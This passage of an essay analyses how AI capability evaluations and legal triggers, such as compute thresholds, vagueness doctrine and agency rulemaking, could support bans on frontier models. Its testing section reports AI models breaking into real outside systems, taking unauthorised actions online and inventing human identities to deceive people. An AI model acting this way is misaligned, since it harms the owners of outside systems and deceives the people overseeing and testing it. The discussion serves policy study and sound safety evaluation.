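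Some of the evidence about AI capabilities also comes from staff surveys, which are less exact than test scores. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In an updated review, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic survey more staff about how they use its models and offer more detailed answer options. Such surveys are a reasonable way to learn whether a model speeds up research, but they would be weak evidence for a criminal charge.

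Evaluators also learn from what happens after release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about Claude Opus 4.6, expressed more confidence because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release wouldn't have that evidence.

### Harm before a verdict

Testing can cause harm. In 2026, Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

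The fourth case happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August, while gathering records for METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. METR had completed its March review of Opus 4.6 before anyone knew that an early version had broken into a real system. The model's record in public use is a separate matter, but the delay in finding this case shows that an absence of known incidents proves little.

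Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test run by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. Agents in the institute's testing also invented human identities to deceive people, according to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026).

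OpenAI slowed development in August after the Hugging Face break-in. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

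These incidents show that a model can do damage before anyone has decided whether it is legal. In the January case, the damage occurred more than six months before the developer noticed. But none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, and better containment would probably have prevented several of them, so they don't show that testing is too dangerous to allow.

Testers normally remove a model's cyber safeguards to see its full ability, and they may give it internet access to make some tasks more realistic. Both choices can improve a test, but they also increase the damage the model can do if containment fails. A law that required thorough tests would therefore also need to regulate where and how developers run them.

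### What other industries do with imperfect tests

Supporters of capability triggers can reply that regulators have never had perfect tests. If 3,000 people take a new medicine in trials and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. Drug regulators approve medicines on evidence like this, keep watching for harm, and can withdraw a product. Aircraft makers can't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per flight-hour by flying, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so they test the parts and calculate the chance that enough of them will fail together.

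These comparisons show that a law can work without certainty, but they also show what AI regulators lack. A company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and a model might attack outside computers during testing, a risk that drug trials don't pose. Aircraft engineers have well-tested theories of how parts fail, whereas Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. The comparison with medicines works best for bans on releasing models that customers would use only through the developer's servers, because the developer can still withdraw them.

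Safety margins can make up for some of the imprecision. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error in estimates of how long tasks take people could shift a model's measured time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A cautious regulator could therefore set the legal limit 2.3 times below the dangerous level. If time horizons double every seven months, as METR originally found, the ban would apply about eight months earlier than it would with a perfect test. Expressing the margin in months avoids some of Lewis's objection and lets a legislature see how much earlier a cautious ban would apply. A margin can't correct for an ability that the tests miss completely.

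Agreed protocols would help address the way scores vary with the test set-up. ARC Prize now publishes labelled results for both of its set-ups. A regulator could similarly require one test with the standard set-up, one with the developer's best set-up and an open attempt by outside experts, and use the highest result.

Embedded evaluators would address the access problem. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk-assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company can't veto the risk analysis they publish. METR (2026) found that deep access in an earlier project let it bound risk without the caveats it had needed before, which is some evidence that this kind of access works. METR also considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising for misalignment than a test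 of one model at release.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the people it assesses, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Those are good reasons not to treat a voluntary arrangement as law enforcement. A statute could fix most of these problems by giving inspectors a permanent right of entry and setting strict rules on conflicts of interest, but it couldn't quickly produce many qualified inspectors. METR's November reviews suggest that even excellent access can leave the central question unanswered.

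### How to find out whether the tests work

An agency could measure the error rates directly. It would train some models in a set to have a hidden ability, then give the whole set to testers who don't know which were altered. The ability could be a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. If the testers found it in all of 29 altered models, the agency could be 95% confident that the test's sensitivity was at least 90%. If they also cleared all of 59 unaltered models, it could be 95% confident that the specificity was at least 95%. Fine-tuning existing models is cheap, so the study would mainly require testers' time. A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that emerges in ordinary training, so the results would be strong but not conclusive evidence.

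The trial could also check whether two teams with equal access reach the same conclusion about the same model. If they often disagreed, the law shouldn't let a developer's freedom depend on either team's judgement. If they nearly always agreed, courts would have more reason to trust a single assessment.

Another check would use commercial models. Before each release, evaluators would record what they think the model can't do and how confident they are. A year later, they would count how many of those things users had got the same model to do. GPT-5.6 Sol's first ARC-AGI-3 score would have been an early warning in such a record, because it understated the model's performance by a factor of three.

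Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators' reasoning and companies can copy safety methods that work. Cotra thinks companies' current claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify cleanly, and that producing better evidence should come first. On that view, a capability ban covering loss of control would be premature because the risk cannot yet be measured well enough, but a ban on models that have demonstrated a specific hacking ability could work with existing tests.

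## Which triggers courts and agencies can apply and keep up to date

Even a trigger that experts can measure accurately may fail as law. In the United States, a court can strike down a criminal ban for being too vague, and an agency may lack the power to update a ban.

### Few training runs, but expensive ones

In Kaplow's analysis, whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends largely on how often people use the law, because the extra cost of a rule comes once and that of a standard comes with each use. Let W be the extra cost of writing the rule, A the extra cost of each use of the standard, and n the number of uses. The rule is cheaper when

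n × A > W, which is the same as n > W / A.

Large training runs are rare, so a rule governing them would apply to few cases. Suppose a precise capability rule, with named tasks and a fixed test procedure, would cost an agency an extra $20 million to write, while a vague standard would cost an extra $2 million per run in legal advice and expert testimony. The rule would pay for itself after ten runs. But a developer facing a vague ban also risks losing the model. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a 10% chance that a court will later outlaw the result adds an expected $7 million per run to the cost of the standard. The rule would then pay for itself by the third run.

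Rapid change weakens the case for detailed rules, because each version covers only the training runs that take place before the agency has to rewrite it. This matters less for a compute limit, which takes little work to write. Standards normally become clearer as courts decide cases, but there are so few developers, and lawsuits take so long, that the first ruling on "superintelligence" might concern a model that nobody uses any more.

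Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A compute limit fits the danger poorly because it is a single number, and a more detailed rule, still fixed in advance, could fit better. A standard can also use a number. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests, for example, that courts hearing damages claims could treat high training compute as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm.

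### Fair notice

A criminal ban must also satisfy the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Under this doctrine, a court can strike down a criminal law that doesn't tell ordinary people what it prohibits or that lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court considers arbitrary enforcement the more important concern, so a legislature has to provide at least minimal guidelines. An AI ban would have very few possible defendants, and if "superintelligence" could describe the best models of four companies, prosecutors could charge only the company whose chief executive had criticised the president.

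The Supreme Court tolerates more vagueness when penalties are civil. In Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), it reasoned that mistakes then have less severe consequences, and that businesses can look up the law and sometimes ask a regulator what it means. Courts would tolerate less vagueness in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act because people who violate it could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but a jury can tell much more easily whether something is a nuclear weapon than whether it is artificial superintelligence.

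The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* lists three related criminal provisions that the Supreme Court struck down for vagueness. The earliest case, Johnson v. United States (2015), bears most directly on AI. The provision lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was serious enough. The Court objected to applying such an uncertain standard to an imagined case, but it didn't question laws under which a jury judges the risk of what a defendant actually did.

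### "Superintelligence" and "equivalent capability"

The bill's ban on systems with precursor traits could be vulnerable under Johnson. If the bill defined those traits only by the words "could lead to" superintelligence, which Reason quotes, a jury would have to imagine how future research might unfold and judge how likely that was. The bill's list of six traits makes the ban more definite, because a prosecutor can point to something a system does now. "Greatly accelerate" is a matter of degree, but juries often decide matters of degree about real events.

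The bill's main definition, as Stan reports it, is harder to defend because, without an official list of tasks, what counts as "most" could depend on which tasks the prosecutor chooses. A court might still uphold the law against a system that beat people at almost everything, since any reasonable list would give the same answer. But the first models companies build will probably be closer to the threshold.

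The bill also covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That wording is fairly clear, but the evidence that a system could do this would be poor. In United States v. Williams (2008), the Supreme Court held that difficulty in proving a fact doesn't make a law vague, as long as it's clear what prosecutors have to prove. So this part of the definition would probably survive, but juries would rarely convict anyone under it. "Disempowerment" is less clear. In the sponsors' early September summary, it included "undermining the U.S. government", which could describe a model that writes effective propaganda. The summary also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to become superintelligent, so a developer's guilt might depend on methods that other people invented later.

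SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause was more definite in one respect because it required developers to compare models on common benchmarks. But it didn't name the benchmarks or specify how close scores had to be to count as similar. A court might well have accepted these omissions, since the bill relied mainly on civil penalties. For a criminal ban, the legislature or an agency would need to name the benchmarks and set a score.

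Courts often narrow a broad criminal law instead of striking it down. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court’s Narrow Construction of Federal Criminal Laws* describes a police officer's appeal under a computer-crime law. The Court limited the law to people who enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, and noted that the government's reading would have made it a crime for employees to read personal email at work. A court could similarly limit the precursor ban to systems close to superintelligence. That would preserve the statute, but developers would have to guess its scope until the ruling, and the narrower reading might exclude systems that Congress meant to ban.

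### The comparison with drug analogues

Drug law already contains something like an equivalent-capability clause. Chemists can get around a list of banned drugs by slightly altering a molecule, so in 1986 Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. The Act treats a new substance intended for human consumption like a banned drug if its chemical structure and its actual or claimed effects are "substantially similar" to those of a drug on the list.

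Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts" that had effects like those of banned stimulants, with labels warning buyers not to consume the product. According to Midpage's *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a summary of the case, the trial judge told the jury that prosecutors had to prove only that McFadden knowingly distributed a substance with effects substantially similar to those of a banned stimulant and intended people to consume it. The jury convicted him on all counts.

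In *McFadden v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge should also have required prosecutors to prove that McFadden knew the substance was controlled, or knew the specific features that made it an analogue. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the error had mattered. It added that even if the statute were ambiguous, the knowledge requirement would ease concerns about vagueness.

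The case suggests that a similarity clause can support prison sentences if prosecutors have to prove knowledge. But the Court didn't need to decide whether "substantially similar" was too vague. In United States v. Forbes (1992), a federal judge in Colorado had found the Act too vague to apply to one drug, because scientists couldn't agree even on how to compare chemical structures. Researchers disagree at least as much about how to compare AI models.

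The comparison is weakest for a ban on training. A chemist can determine a drug's structure before it is sold, but a developer can only predict what an untrained model will be able to do. The Analogue Act also compares new drugs with existing ones, while SB 1047's clause referred to a hypothetical model. Finally, the Sanders and Casar bill would punish recklessness as well as intentional violations, so it couldn't rely fully on the Court's reasoning about knowledge.

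Drug law also lets officials extend the list quickly. The Attorney General can temporarily ban a new drug by order. The Supreme Court upheld this power in Touby v. United States (1991), even though such an order makes new conduct criminal. An AI law could work similarly, with an equivalent-capability clause that covers new models until an agency lists them or changes the limit.

### Who can change the number

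Congress can put a number in the statute or have an agency set it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that a statutory number has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. An agency has more technical expertise and can usually act sooner.

Agencies are still slow. Under the "notice and comment" procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, collects and answers public comments, and then publishes a final version. This takes several months to several years, and the final rule normally takes effect 30 to 60 days later. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls sixfold a year, it falls about fifteenfold during an 18-month rulemaking, so the agency would have to propose the compute threshold it expected to need when the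 rulemaking ended.

An agency can speed up rulemaking by skipping steps for "good cause". In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, waived the 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure by statute or impose a deadline.

The agency also needs clear authority to define the terms. Under Chevron deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute until 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the doctrine in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. An agency's interpretation now counts only as far as it persuades the court.

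*Legal Considerations* uses a dispute over electric motors to illustrate the change. A federal law lets the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for any "small electric motor". In 2010, the department defined the term to include motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small. In 2011, a court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable. Today, the court would choose whichever side's definition fitted the statute better, unless it decided that Congress had implicitly left the definition to the department.

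A federal version of SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause could run into the same problem. An agency would want to announce annually how much compute it takes to match a large 2024 model. If the statute didn't explicitly let the agency set that figure, a developer whose model was just above it could ask a court to reject it. Explicit authority would prevent most such challenges, and it should also cover the rules on which operations count. Loper Bright concerns the meaning of statutes, and courts still generally defer to agencies on facts. An agency's finding that a model broke into a certain browser would therefore be safer in court than its interpretation of "hardened".

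Two other doctrines limit how much power Congress can give agencies. The first, the nondelegation doctrine, bars Congress from giving away its legislative power, but a statute currently needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting in Gundy v. United States (2019), wanted Congress to make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the majority kept the existing test and rejected an argument that Congress had to set a numerical limit on the charges in dispute. A statute that named the dangers and the factors an agency must consider would satisfy the current test, and possibly a stricter one.

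The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle to changing the measure itself. It requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used it in 2022 to strike down a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security set the "technical conditions" that define frontier models. In this example, the bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years, until a new kind of AI becomes highly capable with little compute. If the bureau then added a capability threshold, a court might find that Congress had never clearly authorized the expansion.

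### The limit on supercomputer exports

The United States has set numerical limits on computing power before. In the 1990s, export controls defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. The limit for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia roughly doubled each year, from 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002, under President Bush.

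Raising the MTOPS limit didn't keep the measure useful, because MTOPS described the theoretical speed of one machine and buyers could link many cheaper machines that were each below the limit. According to *Legal Considerations*, the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years after the measure became obsolete. Training compute could become obsolete in a similar way if developers obtain dangerous abilities mainly through distillation or through extra computation when a model is in use. No compute limit would then separate dangerous models from harmless ones, however often an agency revised it.

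The supercomputer limit had to rise, but a compute limit meant to stop a particular dangerous ability would have to fall. This difference affects who asks for an update. Manufacturers lost sales when the supercomputer limit was too low, so they had good reason to complain. Developers benefit when an AI limit is too high, and the public may not notice until something goes wrong.

The law also makes it easier to relax a limit than to tighten one. A federal rule that relieves a restriction is exempt from the usual 30-day wait before taking effect, but an agency that tightens a restriction needs good cause to skip the wait. Lowering a limit can also affect models that were legal when companies built them. The Constitution forbids punishing a developer for training that was lawful at the time, but a ban on possession could still apply to those models once the lower limit took effect. The statute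 would have to give owners time to comply or exempt existing models.

### Ways to keep a falling limit current

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends pairing any compute threshold with a mechanism for updating it. The main mechanisms differ in what happens to the threshold if nobody acts.

| Method | Who decides | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic review date | An agency recommends; the legislature decides | The limit stays the same | The legislature can ignore the advice |
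| Scheduled reductions | The legislature, in advance | The limit keeps falling | The schedule may be too fast or too slow |
| Agency sets the number | The agency | The limit stays the same | Rulemaking is slow, and the measure may become obsolete |
| Agency proposes, Congress approves | Both | The limit stays the same | Congress can block any change by doing nothing |
| Agency sets the number and the measure | The agency | The limit stays the same | Officials get great power, and courts may resist |

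California's SB 53 relies on annual reviews to stay up to date. Under S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, Congress would have to approve any new definition, according to Congress Docket's summary. This would prevent an agency from extending a ban on its own, but it is a poor way to keep up with better training methods.

Scheduled reductions have a precedent in environmental law. In 2020, Congress passed a law that reduces American production and imports of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, in steps to 15% of their earlier level by 2036. Under a similar schedule for AI, developers would know the limit years in advance, and the agency wouldn't have to defend its authority each time the number fell. However, the warming effect of a tonne of gas doesn't change, while nobody knows how fast AI training will become more efficient. A limit that starts at 10^26 operations and halves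 every year would be 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. If efficiency had improved sixfold a year instead of doubling, that limit would be 27 times too high. If the legislature had planned for sixfold gains and efficiency had only doubled, the limit would be 27 times too low and could outlaw many harmless models.

A better version would let an agency adjust the yearly reductions in the compute limit. The limit would fall on schedule unless the agency published evidence that a smaller reduction, or none, was enough. If the agency lacked the staff to do this, the limit would keep falling, which would give developers a reason to produce the evidence. Someone who thinks the danger is small would prefer that the limit stay the same unless the agency published evidence that it should fall.

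If compute stops being a useful measure, an agency would need the power to replace it. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute thresholds but not use a different measure. A federal law could name the abilities it was meant to prevent and explicitly let the agency switch to capability tests if compute no longer identified models with those abilities. That wording would help the law withstand challenges under the major questions and nondelegation doctrines. It would also let unelected officials decide what kinds of AI it is a crime to build, so Congress might reasonably limit the agency to a short list of permitted measures.

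A ban on a specific ability needs less updating. If Congress forbids releasing a model that can take over a certain kind of computer without help, the agency only has to replace tests that become too easy. It would have to keep the test tasks secret so that developers couldn't train on them, which makes fair notice harder. But the agency could still publish the forbidden ability, the test procedure and the pass mark, and give each developer a ruling before release. A developer that released a model despite a ruling against it would know that the model was illegal, so prosecutors could show the kind of knowledge that the Supreme Court required in McFadden's case.
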